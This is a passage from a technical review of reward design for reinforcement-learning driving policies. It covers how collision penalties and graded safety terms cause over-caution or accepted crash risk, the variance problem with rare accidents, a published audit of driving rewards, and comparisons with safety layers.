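| Ratio w_p / w_s | Acceleration with the best score | Spare distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −4.9 m/s² | 10.0 m | Safe |
| 1.7 | −2.2 m/s² | 5.5 m | Safe |
| 1.8 | 0.2 m/s² | 1.3 m | Safe |
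| 1.85 | 1.4 m/s² | −0.9 m | Unsafe |
| 2.0 | 3.0 m/s² | −3.9 m | Unsafe |

At any ratio below about 1.59, the car brakes hard, at 4.9 m/s², which restores the full 10 metres. Above about 1.83, which is only 15 percent higher, it accelerates so much that it can no longer stop in time to avoid a crash.

A designer who tested the car at this speed might choose a ratio of 1.7. The next table uses the same ratio at other speeds. In each row, the gap is just large enough for the car to hold its speed safely, so any acceleration above zero is unsafe.

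| Speed | Gap | Acceleration with the best score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 13.3 m | 3.0 m/s² | Unsafe |
| 15 m/s | 26.3 m | 3.0 m/s² | Unsafe |
| 20 m/s | 43.3 m | −2.2 m/s² | Safe |
| 25 m/s | 64.6 m | −4.7 m/s² | Safe |
| 30 m/s | 90.0 m | −3.9 m/s² | Safe |

At 10 m/s, the car accelerates fully and will hit the truck at about 6 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can from the next step on. At 30 m/s, it brakes at 3.9 m/s² although it could safely have held its speed. The same weight is too low at 10 m/s and too high at 30 m/s because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. When the car is close to holding a steady speed, accelerating by one more m/s² reduces the spare distance by 0.96 metres at 10 m/s, 1.8 metres at 20 m/s and 2.6 metres at 30 m/s, while the designer's exchange rate stays at 1.7 metres per m/s².

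The example covers a single step, with no look-ahead. A trained policy maximises its return over the whole drive, so if the reward also contained a large collision penalty, the policy could learn that accelerating from 10 m/s leads to a crash. The collision penalty would not correct the needless braking at 30 m/s, because it does not apply to safe actions. The designer could let the weight vary with speed, but finding the right weight for each speed requires the stopping-distance formula, which also defines the safe set.

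### A penalty exactly at the boundary

Supporters of safety terms can reasonably reply that the fault lies in the graded shape of the penalty. If a fixed penalty instead applies whenever the spare distance is negative, and each m/s² of acceleration earns one point, the rewards for any two accelerations differ by at most 9 points before the penalty. Any penalty above 9 therefore makes every unsafe action worse than every safe one, at every speed and gap where a safe action exists. The car 45 metres from the truck then accelerates at 0.92 m/s², exactly as it does under the policy restricted to safe actions. The fixed penalty doesn't exclude any safe actions because it applies only to unsafe ones.

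*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version of the earlier result on collision penalties. If a system behaves predictably and every unavoidable failure happens within a fixed time, there is a finite failure penalty above which the best policies avoid every avoidable failure and earn as much as the best policies restricted to staying safe. Raising the penalty further does no harm. *ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty at which the best policy minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

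The size of the penalty needed depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite earned one point only for being at rest at the target position, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned points for being near the target at any speed, it could collect them while already on its way to a failure, and the penalty had to be 111. With a reward that subtracted points for high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to be 136. A driving reward that adds points for speed or subtracts them for delay creates the same two problems.

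The proof therefore shows that a safety term need not make a policy too cautious, but Massiani and colleagues name several gaps between the proof and practice. Engineers rarely know the boundary accurately. The proof also does not cover random disturbances, and Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to reduce performance if these disturbances leave no state from which the system can be guaranteed to avoid failure. They also consider it an open question whether the result holds for neural networks.

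Designers who accept a small risk instead of none face a further limit. In a simple example with one safe and one risky action, Massiani and colleagues show that only one penalty is consistent with the accepted level of risk. At that penalty, both actions are worth the same, so a policy scores the same whether it never, sometimes or always takes the risky action, and training could produce any of these policies.

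### Why designers use graded terms

A penalty that applies only on impact gives the learner little information about which actions led to the collision, so designers often add graded terms. The penalty in the truck example was more informative because it applied as soon as the car could no longer stop, but it required the exact boundary of the safe set, which designers of real systems usually do not have.

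*Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning with Expert Demonstrations for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) combines a penalty of 10 for a collision with a graded penalty for other road users inside two fan-shaped zones in front of the car, one long-range and one short-range. The stated purpose of the graded penalty is to give the learner more information. It is removed when the car slows down or waits in a traffic jam, because it could otherwise punish sensible behaviour.

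*LA-RL* attributes overly conservative driving to penalties for impact alone, and adds a time-to-collision term as part of its remedy. Graded terms are therefore not the only safety terms blamed for too much caution.

*RefineDrive* (2026) combines a sharp boundary with a graded term. It first checks whether a planned trajectory avoids collisions, stays on the drivable area and keeps a sufficient time to collision. Only trajectories that pass all three checks receive a bonus of 2 and a reward for progress, so every safe trajectory earns more than every unsafe one. The design also scores safety margins continuously, and it lowers the weight of this score from 1 to 0.5 for trajectories that pass.

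That still leaves an incentive for extra clearance. The margin score has a weight of 0.5 and the progress reward has a weight of 0.25, so if both scores run from 0 to 1, an extra 0.1 of margin is worth as much as 0.2 of progress. The bonus prevents the error that the car made at 10 m/s in the truck example, but the margin score could still cause a milder form of the error at 30 m/s. That depends on how the margin score levels off and whether the checks are strict enough to make extra clearance unnecessary.

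### How errors turn a sharp penalty into a margin

Even a sharp penalty can discourage safe actions if the policy can't tell exactly where the boundary is. Suppose the car's measurement of the gap has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 metre, so the error is below 1 metre about two thirds of the time. An action that seems just safe may then be unsafe, and its expected penalty is the full penalty times the probability that the action is unsafe. The table gives the best acceleration at 20 m/s when the measured gap is 45 metres and each m/s² is again worth one point.

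| Penalty | Best acceleration, exact gap | Best acceleration, uncertain gap | Spare distance the car keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 m/s² | −0.2 m/s² | 2.0 m |
| 100 | 0.92 m/s² | −0.7 m/s² | 2.9 m |
| 10,000 | 0.92 m/s² | −1.4 m/s² | 4.2 m |

When the size of the gap is uncertain, a larger penalty makes the car more cautious, but only slightly. Multiplying the penalty by a thousand adds 2.2 metres of margin. Much of this margin is sensible, since a car that cannot measure a gap exactly should not use all of it.

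Errors in the neural network have a similar effect and are harder to justify. The true value of an action drops suddenly at the boundary, from high to very low, and a network trained on limited examples tends to smooth out this drop. It then underestimates the value of safe actions near the boundary and overestimates the value of unsafe ones.

In *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), the penalty is 36,500 points for a collision at the top speed of 6 m/s and 4 points per step for standing still. The paper reports that this makes the values rise drastically near collisions. To make learning easier, the method trains one network output for collision risk and another for efficiency and smoothness, then adds them.

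The learning algorithm can add its own safety margin. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which is popular in driving research, gives the policy a bonus for varying its actions. The bonus helps the policy explore, and a setting called the temperature controls its size. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bonus also pushes the policy away from danger. Fewer actions are safe near a boundary, so a policy that avoids the unsafe ones can vary its actions less there and gets a smaller bonus.

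This effect appears in a grid world with a cliff, where one of the four possible moves from each cell beside the cliff leads over the edge. As the temperature rises, the most likely path moves further from the edge and takes longer to reach the target. In another test, a pendulum is rewarded more the closer it leans to 40 degrees, an angle from which its motor cannot keep it from falling. It leans less as the temperature rises. A simulated hopping robot moved more slowly at higher temperatures, and in some cases it learned to stand still.

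The extra distance has a benefit, because the policies trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger random disturbances. The experiments involve no cars, but they suggest that when a driving policy trained with SAC seems too cautious, the temperature may be a cause as well as the safety term. Comparing two rewards at the same temperature would only partly separate these causes, because the temperature's effect also depends on the penalty.

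### Cars that do not move

At its most extreme, caution keeps the car from moving at all, and researchers have reported several causes. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) warns that too small a weight on the desired speed produces a car that drives very slowly or stops completely. In *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors* (2022), one term gave the car points whenever the surrounding traffic posed little threat. The car could collect these points while stationary with the emergency brake on, and it learned to do so. A term that only subtracted points for danger would not have created this particular incentive.

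Knox and colleagues describe how a large collision penalty can make a policy too cautious early in training. The policy drives badly at first, so the algorithm correctly learns that driving with the current policy is worse than standing still. The car then stops and gains no further experience from which the policy could learn to drive safely. They call this a "conservative local optimum of not moving".

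If reaching the goal adds 1 to the reward and a collision subtracts 5, for example, driving earns more reward than standing still only when the policy crashes in fewer than one in six drives. A trained policy may crash in one drive out of a hundred, so it does better by driving. But an untrained policy may crash far more often than one in six, and it may learn to stand still before it learns to drive safely enough.

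Huang and colleagues report an apparently clear case of a safety term making a policy too cautious. They trained a policy in the CARLA simulator with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. They compared it with a policy whose reward was a weighted sum of speed, collisions, lane position and smooth steering, and with one trained by their own method, in which vision-language models judge the danger. The figures are averages over three training runs, at the end of training.

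| Reward | Distance per drive | Average speed | Drives with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 14 m | 15.2 km/h | 8.3% |
| Weighted sum | 561 m | 25.1 km/h | 29.3% |
| Vision-language models | 1,347 m | 23.1 km/h | 19.0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the policy in the first row avoided risk by hardly moving. The average speed fits that explanation poorly, because a car at 15 km/h covers 14 metres in less than four seconds. A drive also ended when the car strayed more than 3 metres from the centre of its lane, and the collision-only reward included no penalty for this. Some of the cars may therefore have left their lane almost immediately instead of standing still.

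This reward also gave the car no reason to drive anywhere, so the result is weak evidence about a collision penalty combined with a reward for progress. The weighted sum did include both, and it did not produce a cautious car. Its policy was the fastest of the twelve that Huang and colleagues tested, and it crashed in almost three drives out of ten.

### A penalty against a restricted learner, 2019

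*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment close to the comparison proposed at the start of this section. A simulated car had to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights while avoiding a pedestrian, another car or both. At each step it could brake at 4 or 2 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s².

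One learner could use all four actions. It received 1 point for reaching the goal, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each action. The researchers varied the collision penalty between 1 and 5 and the action penalty between 0 and 0.05. The other learner could choose only acceptable actions, meaning those after which the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal without a collision exceeded 99.99 percent. The program had calculated these probabilities in advance on a grid of positions and speeds. When the car had to avoid both the pedestrian and the other car, the program allowed only actions that were acceptable for each of them separately.

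The table gives the results of 10,000 simulated turns.

| Situation | Penalty: collisions | Penalty: steps to cross | Restricted: collisions | Restricted: steps to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.63% | 22.7 | 0.00% | 17.2 |
| Car | 0.20% | 14.8 | 0.00% | 22.4 |
| Both | 0.96% | 22.2 | 0.00% | 28.5 |

With only a pedestrian to avoid, the learner with the penalty took about a third longer to cross and still had 63 collisions. Critics of safety terms predict this combination of needless delay and remaining danger. In the other two situations, it crossed faster than the restricted learner but had some collisions, so those results do not show excessive caution.

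Bouton and colleagues also plotted collision rate against crossing time for many combinations of penalty and action charge, with both road users present. The restricted learner reached combinations of safety and speed that the other learner did not reach with any weights they tried. This is stronger evidence than a single pair of results, because one badly chosen weight can't explain the gap.

With a collision penalty of 5, the car stayed at its starting position. By the calculation above, a policy that crashed in about 1 percent of drives would have earned far more than one that stayed still, so the car probably didn't move because learning failed, not because staying still earned the most reward. Among the penalties that left the car reasonably quick, 1.5 gave the safest policy.

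But the restricted learner had a considerable advantage, because the program computed its acceptable actions from a model of the same simulated traffic it was tested in. Both learners used small networks, with three layers of 32 units, and faced at most two other road users. Zero collisions in 10,000 turns is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.03 percent. The experiment shows that tuning a penalty can leave a policy both slower and less safe than necessary, but it does not measure the size of this effect in today's much larger policies.

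### Driving under a near-zero cost limit, 2026

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) reports an experiment that gives a clearer view of where caution comes from. The policies were trained in SMARTS, a simulator in which the surrounding vehicles react to the car. The tasks were to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway, to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights and to turn left at a T-junction. The reward was the distance travelled in metres, plus 30 for reaching the goal. A collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side of the road each had a cost of 10, and the limit on the average cost per drive was 0.01. A drive timed out if it did not reach the goal within 60 seconds.

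The paper that introduced COX-Q compares it with several other methods, including CAL, which deliberately overestimates cost, and a version of ORAC that uses the same kind of value networks as COX-Q. COX-Q, CAL and ORAC all enforce the cost limit with a self-adjusting penalty. ORAC and COX-Q differ mainly in how the car tries out new actions during training.

Both look for actions that might bring more reward or less cost than the current choice. These aims can conflict, for instance when pulling out to overtake could bring more progress but also more risk. When they do, COX-Q adjusts the direction of its search so that the estimated reward does not fall and the estimated cost does not rise. The table gives the number of collisions and timeouts in 2,000 test drives per task.

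| Task | CAL: collisions / timeouts | ORAC: collisions / timeouts | COX-Q: collisions / timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 186 / 1 | 97 / 887 | 99 / 0 |
| Intersection | 23 / 1 | 18 / 12 | 12 / 0 |
| T-junction | 36 / 17 | 28 / 86 | 21 / 5 |

In the overtaking task, the ORAC policy failed to finish in 44 percent of its drives, while the COX-Q policy always finished unless it crashed or left the road. Both had the same reward, cost and limit, so the safety term alone cannot explain the ORAC policy's caution. That caution also made it no safer, since it had 97 collisions while completing 1,013 drives, and the COX-Q policy had 99 while completing 1,897.

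During training for this task, the ORAC policy collided or left the road 3,215 times, about twice as often as COX-Q. This would fit the explanation by Knox and colleagues that a learner that crashes often can get more reward by not attempting the task, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

The comparison has important weaknesses. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per task because training took so long, so the 887 timeouts could come from one unlucky run. They also had to write their own version of ORAC because its code was not available. The results do not include crossing times, so the COX-Q policy may have driven more slowly than necessary without reaching the 60-second limit. The policy was still far from cautious, with 99 collisions, or 5 percent of the drives. Li and colleagues attribute some of these collisions to the simulator, in which other vehicles change lane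 instantly and without signalling.

The number of network updates per simulated step also affected how cautious the policies became. The original version of CAL makes 20. Li and colleagues found that updating this often quickly made policies too conservative when costs apply only after an unsafe event, as they do here, so they reduced the number to one.

### What the same researchers learned about reward design

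Li and colleagues report in an appendix that they tried and abandoned costs based on the time to collision or on a field of risk around each vehicle. These costs made the policy learn faster at first, but the final policy was worse than with the plain cost for unsafe events. They suggest that such measures cover only certain kinds of possible collision and so keep the policy from exploring other good solutions. This is the shrinking effect, but the appendix gives no figures for it and does not say whether the final policies were slower, less safe or both.

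The observation may be compatible with the earlier CARLA experiment at intersections, even though a graded risk term lowered the collision rate there. The policies in that experiment still crashed often, so they may have been at the stage of learning where a graded term helps most. Testing this would require training policies with and without the term until neither improved further.

The appendix also reports a failure unrelated to caution. When the penalty for a collision was larger than the penalty for leaving the road, the car learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding the collision. The problem was worst when avoiding the collision took several correct actions in a row. Li and colleagues therefore gave all unsafe events the same penalty.

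### Comparing policies at equal collision rates

Neither experiment measures how much a safety term reduces progress in general. Researchers would have to compare equally safe policies to measure that. If one policy crosses an intersection in 22 steps with a collision rate of 1 percent and another takes 28 steps with no collisions, the slower one may be too cautious or may need the extra time to avoid collisions. If both collide in 0.1 percent of drives and one still takes six steps longer, the extra steps result from its design and don't lower its collision rate relative to the other policy.

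Reporting both collisions and speed is a first step toward judging whether a safety term makes the policy too cautious. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) plots the share of drives without a collision against average speed for each method and traffic density. In one of its tests, speed fell by less than 10 percent while the collision rate rose from 0 to 13.4 percent, so the speeds alone would have made the change look harmless.

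Progress and safety do not always trade off against each other, either. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) adjusted the weights for collisions and overtaking in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 to match a preference for aggressive driving. The resulting policies hit other cars and left the track more often than policies trained on the default reward. They did not overtake significantly more or finish in better positions, partly because contact can spin a car round and the ground beside the track slows it down. A policy trained with a low collision weight therefore does not reliably show how fast a car could drive.

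A better reference is the policy restricted to a computed safe set, as in the 2019 experiment. Researchers could train it alongside policies with a graded term and policies with a penalty on impact, using the same algorithm and network. They would need to train each policy with a safety term at many weights to produce a full curve of collision rate against travel time, and several times at each weight, because a single run can end with a car that never overtakes. Measuring a collision rate to within about 10 percent of its value takes around 100 collisions, which means 10,000 test drives for a policy that crashes in 1 percent of them and 100,000 for one that crashes in 0.1 percent.

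## Whether a policy with a safety term can still crash

The safer a policy is, the more test drives it takes to measure how often it crashes. A learning algorithm has the same difficulty, because it must estimate the effect of crashes from its training drives. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to safety terms for this reason, arguing that when crashes are very rare, a crash penalty either hardly changes the average return or makes that average too hard to estimate.

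### A penalty of ten billion points

The paper's example is an overtaking manoeuvre. A drive with an accident has a return of −r. Every other drive has a return between −1 and 1, which is higher for a smooth, completed manoeuvre than for staying behind the slow vehicle. If a fraction p of the drives end in an accident, accidents lower the expected return by only pr.

With a penalty of 1,000, for example, a bolder policy might gain 0.1 points per drive by completing the manoeuvre more often. It then scores better overall as long as it adds fewer than one accident per 10,000 drives. If the penalty r is to rule out even one accident per billion drives (a probability p of 10⁻⁹), the expected loss pr must exceed anything the policy could gain by taking that risk. The other returns differ by at most 2, so r must be more than 2 billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask for a penalty much larger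 than 1/p.

A penalty of 10¹⁰ meets that condition. The expected loss is then 10 points per drive, five times the largest possible gain. But the paper also proves a lower bound on the variance of the return:

variance ≥ (p − p²)r² − 2p(1 − p)r − (1 − p)² ≈ pr²

Here the bound on the variance is 10¹¹ minus 121. Without accidents, the variance could not exceed 1. The standard deviation rises to about 316,000 points, while the differences in driving style that the policy should also learn change the reward by only a fraction of a point.

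In practice, the algorithm averages over batches of drives. If a batch contains 10,000 drives, about 99,999 batches out of 100,000 include no accident, so the penalty doesn't affect what the policy learns from them. The remaining batch includes one accident, which lowers the batch's average return by a million points. The algorithm then makes every action in that drive much less likely, including those that had nothing to do with the accident.

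A common way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from each return. This barely helps here, because subtracting an average of about −10 from a return of −10 billion leaves it almost unchanged. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the algorithm would have to estimate the baseline from the same high-variance returns.

A smaller penalty does not make accidents easier to estimate either. Accidents contribute a mean of −pr to the return, with a standard deviation of about r√p, so the ratio between the two depends only on p. Whatever the penalty, a reliable estimate needs about 100 accidents, which take 100 billion drives to observe. A large penalty also adds noise that hides the rest of the reward.

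A penalty that large is needed only in the worst case, where the policy gains a lot by taking the risk. If a risky pass gains only a thousandth of a point and adds one accident per billion drives, a penalty of just over a million is enough to deter it. If the policy gains nothing from the risk, any penalty is enough.

### What simulation and better sampling change

The argument concerns learning from sampled outcomes, and simulators now produce far more samples than they did in 2016. A drive in the paper's double-merge task lasts about 25 seconds, so a billion drives add up to about 790 years of driving. The self-play system Gigaflow simulates that much driving in 19 hours. Its ten days of training equal almost 13 billion such drives, which would include about 13 accidents if the probability of an accident per drive were p = 10⁻⁹.

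Thirteen accidents show that a danger exists, but they are too few to guide many small improvements. Detecting that a change has halved the accident rate would take about 24 billion drives with each version. The expected accident counts would then be 24 and 12, a difference of about two standard deviations. At Gigaflow's speed, this single comparison would take 38 days.

This difficulty grows during training. An untrained policy crashes often, so it has plenty of failures to learn from, but each improvement leaves fewer. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) treats this as a general problem of deep learning. It shows that a learner can use only safety-critical samples without biasing the result if the other samples contribute nothing on average to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network. If one sample in a million is critical, and critical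 samples have gradients of typical size, leaving out the rest reduces the variance by a factor of at least a million.

A driving policy meets the first condition only in part, because it also learns about progress and comfort from ordinary drives. The condition suits a program that only looks for crashes, and Liu and Feng have used the idea this way, training simulated traffic to provoke the car under test. An earlier version, Liu and Feng's *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), adds that the critical samples must include near misses. A learner needs examples of avoiding a crash as well as of having one.

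Another remedy is to generate dangerous scenes and correct for their frequency afterwards. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* describes this method, called importance sampling, for estimating accident rates. The method draws each scene with a chosen probability q instead of its natural probability P, and multiplies its result by P/q.

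If another driver runs a red light in front of the car in one drive per million, and the car crashes in one of every thousand such cases, the accident rate is 10⁻⁹ per drive. If the simulator instead includes a red-light runner in every second drive, it produces a crash every 2,000 drives, and each crash gets a weight of 0.000002. With a penalty of 10¹⁰ per crash, the expected loss is still 10, but its variance falls from 10¹¹ to about 200,000. Without the weights, the policy would train as if half of all drives included a red-light runner, and it would probably be too cautious on real roads.

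This works only if the designers know which scenes are dangerous and how common they are. Liu and Feng also warn that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which has limited most such tests to short scenes with few other road users. Later methods use learning to search for dangerous scenes. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021), an adversary learns to steer the simulated surroundings towards rare failures. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) develops two estimators that resemble reinforcement-learning algorithms. Both papers measure how often a finished policy fails.

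In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a driving policy against an adversary that tries to cause collisions. The adversary can intervene only a limited number of times, so it has to find the moments when intervening is most likely to cause a collision. The driving policy balances safety against efficiency, and its reward is not simply the negative of the adversary's. This setup makes training more realistic than letting the adversary intervene at every moment.

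Value functions can help in a different way, by splitting a rare accident into more common steps. If an accident requires three events in sequence, each with a probability of one in a thousand, it occurs once in a billion ordinary drives. A simulator can save the situation after the first event and start a thousand new drives from there, then do the same after the second event. On average, it needs about 3,000 drives to reach the accident. With a penalty of 10¹⁰, the value function then assigns an expected loss of 10 million points after the second event, 10,000 after the first and 10 at the start. Without the restarts, a value function has to learn from the same few accidents as any other method, although it may generalize to similar situations.

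*ScenePilot* (2026) combines several of these remedies to train a network that predicts risk. One policy creates hazardous encounters over a total of 400,000 simulation steps across eight types of scene. The risk network learns from collisions, a graded signal based on distance, and its own predictions for the next step. If near misses are a thousand times as common as accidents, a graded signal gives the learner one example per million drives instead of one per billion. But a policy that minimises near misses does not necessarily minimise accidents.

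Together, these methods overcome most of the variance problem for accidents that a simulator can produce. They don't help with dangers that nobody has modelled, and a low accident rate in simulation proves little if the simulated traffic is unrealistic. Liu and Feng note that human drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles on real roads, and that showing a car is as safe as a human driver may take hundreds of millions of miles of road testing, sometimes hundreds of billions.

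Moving safety into a filter does not remove this problem. Liu and Feng point out that engineers can hardly check the assumptions behind formal safety methods against every rare event. If, once in a billion drives, the car ahead brakes harder than the filter's designers assumed, tests will almost never reveal it.

### How many crashes published rewards accept

The variance argument assumes that designers want a very low accident rate and set the penalty accordingly. Knox and colleagues checked whether published rewards meet even a modest standard. They examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail, usually with help from the original researchers. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a drive.

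The audit uses eight checks. Failing any of the first five reveals a fault in the reward, while failing one of the last three is a warning.

| Check | Problem it looks for |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring the outcome |
| 2. Order of preference | A drive that people consider worse gets a higher score |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would |
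| 4. Loopholes | Trained policies behave badly because the reward encourages it |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Something important, such as passenger experience, has no term |
| 6. Redundancy | Two terms count the same outcome |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked right |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They had enough information to calculate scores under nine of the ten reward functions, and the crash scored higher under seven of those.

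A 2019 paper on urban driving shows how a policy with a safety term can still crash. Its reward is calculated ten times a second. At 5 m/s, the speed with the highest reward, the car earns 5 points each time, minus 0.1 for the time taken. A collision subtracts 10 points, about as much as the car earns in 0.2 seconds. A car that drives at 5 m/s for ten seconds and then crashes scores 480 points, while a car that stays parked until the 50-second time limit scores −50.

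The third check asks how often a policy may crash before the reward favours staying parked. At that point, the following equation holds:

return when parked = s × return of a successful drive + (1 − s) × return of a crash

where s is the share of successful drives. Knox and colleagues converted s into kilometres per collision and compared the result with estimates for American drivers. For a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, they took the crash rate of that age group and multiplied it by 37. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that. The strictest would still approve of a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

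The strictest reward subtracts 25,500 points for a collision at 5 m/s and 1 point for every second until the car arrives. A car that stays parked for the full 120 seconds loses 120 points, and one that arrives after 30 seconds loses about 30. Driving therefore scores better than parking as long as fewer than about one drive in 280 ends in a crash at that speed. Even with a collision penalty much larger than its other terms, a reward can still favor driving at a crash rate far higher than any human driver would accept.

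These figures are minimum standards and do not predict how often a trained policy crashes. Even under a lenient reward, a policy scores better by avoiding a collision if it can do so without losing time. The reward's tolerance for collisions matters when taking a risk saves time.

### Shaping terms that change the best policy

Knox and colleagues found shaping in at least 13 of the 19 papers. To speed up learning, shaping adds rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good outcomes, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. The policy may then pursue these rewards at the expense of the outcomes. For example, one of the rewards penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In the racing paper, the researchers reported that their cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept them near the centre of the track.

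Some ways of adding hints to the reward don't change which policy is best. The best-known method assigns each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. If the potential is zero at the end of the drive, these additions cancel over the whole drive, except for a fixed amount that depends on the starting state. Suppose the potential is −1 close to another vehicle and 0 elsewhere, and ignore discounting. The car loses one point when it comes close and regains it when it moves away, so the learner gets an early warning, but a safe pass doesn't lower the total reward.

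An ordinary closeness penalty does not later return the points it deducts, so it can change which policy is best. None of the eight papers with reward shaping that Knox and colleagues studied in detail separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether those terms left the best policy unchanged.

The same principle allows a designer to change the collision penalty during training. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty, so that the policy does not learn to stand still, and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The final policy then learns from the intended reward.

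### Rewards published since 2023

The audit covers older papers, and nobody appears to have repeated it on the same scale. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from Knox's manual checks, some of which they consider impractical in complex traffic. They suggest automatic searches for dangerous scenes as a first step towards a better method. They also criticise fixed collision penalties, which are the same for a minor bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Most of the papers in that review predate 2023, but Li and colleagues confirm in their 2025 survey that the weighted sum is still the usual form of reward.

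The 2026 reward by Rowe and colleagues, whose main terms appear in the first section, passes the parking check because a parked car scores 0 and a car that crashes at 10 m/s halfway through a 20-second drive scores about −4. But a successful drive scores only about 1.05, so driving has a higher expected score than parking as long as fewer than about one drive in five ends in a crash. For a 200-metre drive, Knox's formula puts that threshold at 0.86 kilometres per collision. To raise it to 100,000 kilometres per collision, the penalty would have to be about 525,000 points instead of 4.

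Other recent designs have stricter objectives than most of those in the audit, but their policies still crashed in tests. *RefineDrive* and the penalty that Hu and colleagues derive both ensure that no gain in progress can make up for a crash that is certain to happen. The cost limit that Li, Kooij and Spaan used in 2026 allows one unsafe event per 1,000 drives, however much reward a risk brings.

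### Shaping against a safety layer, 2018

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) tested whether better reward shaping could prevent every violation. In two of the four tasks, a ball had to follow a moving target inside a bounded region, in one dimension or three. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Crossing the boundary or touching a wall ended the run.

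The researchers penalised the policy for coming too close to the boundary. The penalty was as large as the ordinary reward, 1 point for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23 (the corridor is 1 unit wide), and trained ten policies for each.

Their alternative was a safety layer that uses projection. Before training, a small network learns from 1,000 runs with random actions how each action changes the distance to a boundary. The layer uses the network's predictions to correct unsafe actions. For example, if the ball is at 0.85, the limit is 0.9 and each unit of velocity moves the ball by 0.1 before the next decision, a proposed velocity of 1 would take the ball to 0.95, so the layer reduces the velocity to 0.5.

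| Method | Violations | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping, no layer | Many in every task | Reasonable in the one-dimensional ball task, mostly poor elsewhere |
| Best shaping width for each task | Many in every task | Better for the ball, strongly negative for the spaceship |
| Safety layer | None in any of the 40 training runs | Highest in all four tasks |

No zone width prevented the violations, and the best width differed from task to task with no clear pattern. Dalal and colleagues varied only the width of the zone, not the size of the penalty, so a larger penalty might have done better. Part of the layer's advantage came from making learning easier, because the spaceship earned its reward only at the target and an unprotected ship usually hit a wall before it got there.

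The count of zero violations excludes the random runs before training, which could also end in violations. The layer predicts only one step ahead and uses a small safety margin to allow for momentum. At 20 m/s, a car would need a margin of at least its stopping distance, which was 33 metres in the truck example.

Bouton and colleagues varied the size of the penalty in their left-turn experiment, which is probably still the closest equivalent on a driving task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* is a more recent comparison of learning methods. It counts collisions during training separately from those afterwards, and its baselines include a learner with a self-adjusting penalty. Neither experiment shows how a wide range of fixed penalties would perform in a large modern policy.

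### Three causes of a crash

A policy with a safety term can crash because taking the risk earns more reward, because training did not find the best policy for that reward, or because training never included the situation. Published results often don't show which cause applies. Knox and colleagues criticise most of the papers that use reward shaping for reporting collisions or similar measures but not the return. Without the return, a reader can't tell whether a bad policy earned a high return or the algorithm failed to find a better policy.

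Engineers can investigate a crash with a method that Knox and colleagues propose for finding loopholes. They reconstruct the scene in a simulator, change the car's behaviour just enough to avoid the crash, and score both versions with the same reward function. Because a risky action usually ends well, they should average the scores over many possible continuations, not just the one that led to the crash.

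| Cause | Evidence | Effect of a larger collision penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favours the risk | The risky action has the higher expected return | Lowers the risk the reward accepts, but not to zero |
| Training missed the best policy | The safe action has the higher expected return, and similar scenes were common in training | Uncertain, and may make learning harder |
| The situation was absent from training | Training included no similar scene | None, because the penalty never applied there |

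A better weight reliably fixes only the first cause. In the 2019 reward, where the crash penalty equaled the reward for 0.2 seconds of driving, raising the penalty would make parking score higher than crashing. The penalty has to grow as the accepted risk falls. If taking a risk gains one point, the penalty has to be a thousand points to limit crashes to one in a thousand cases, and a billion points to limit them to one in a billion. A penalty that large brings back the variance problem, so fixing the first cause can make the second worse.

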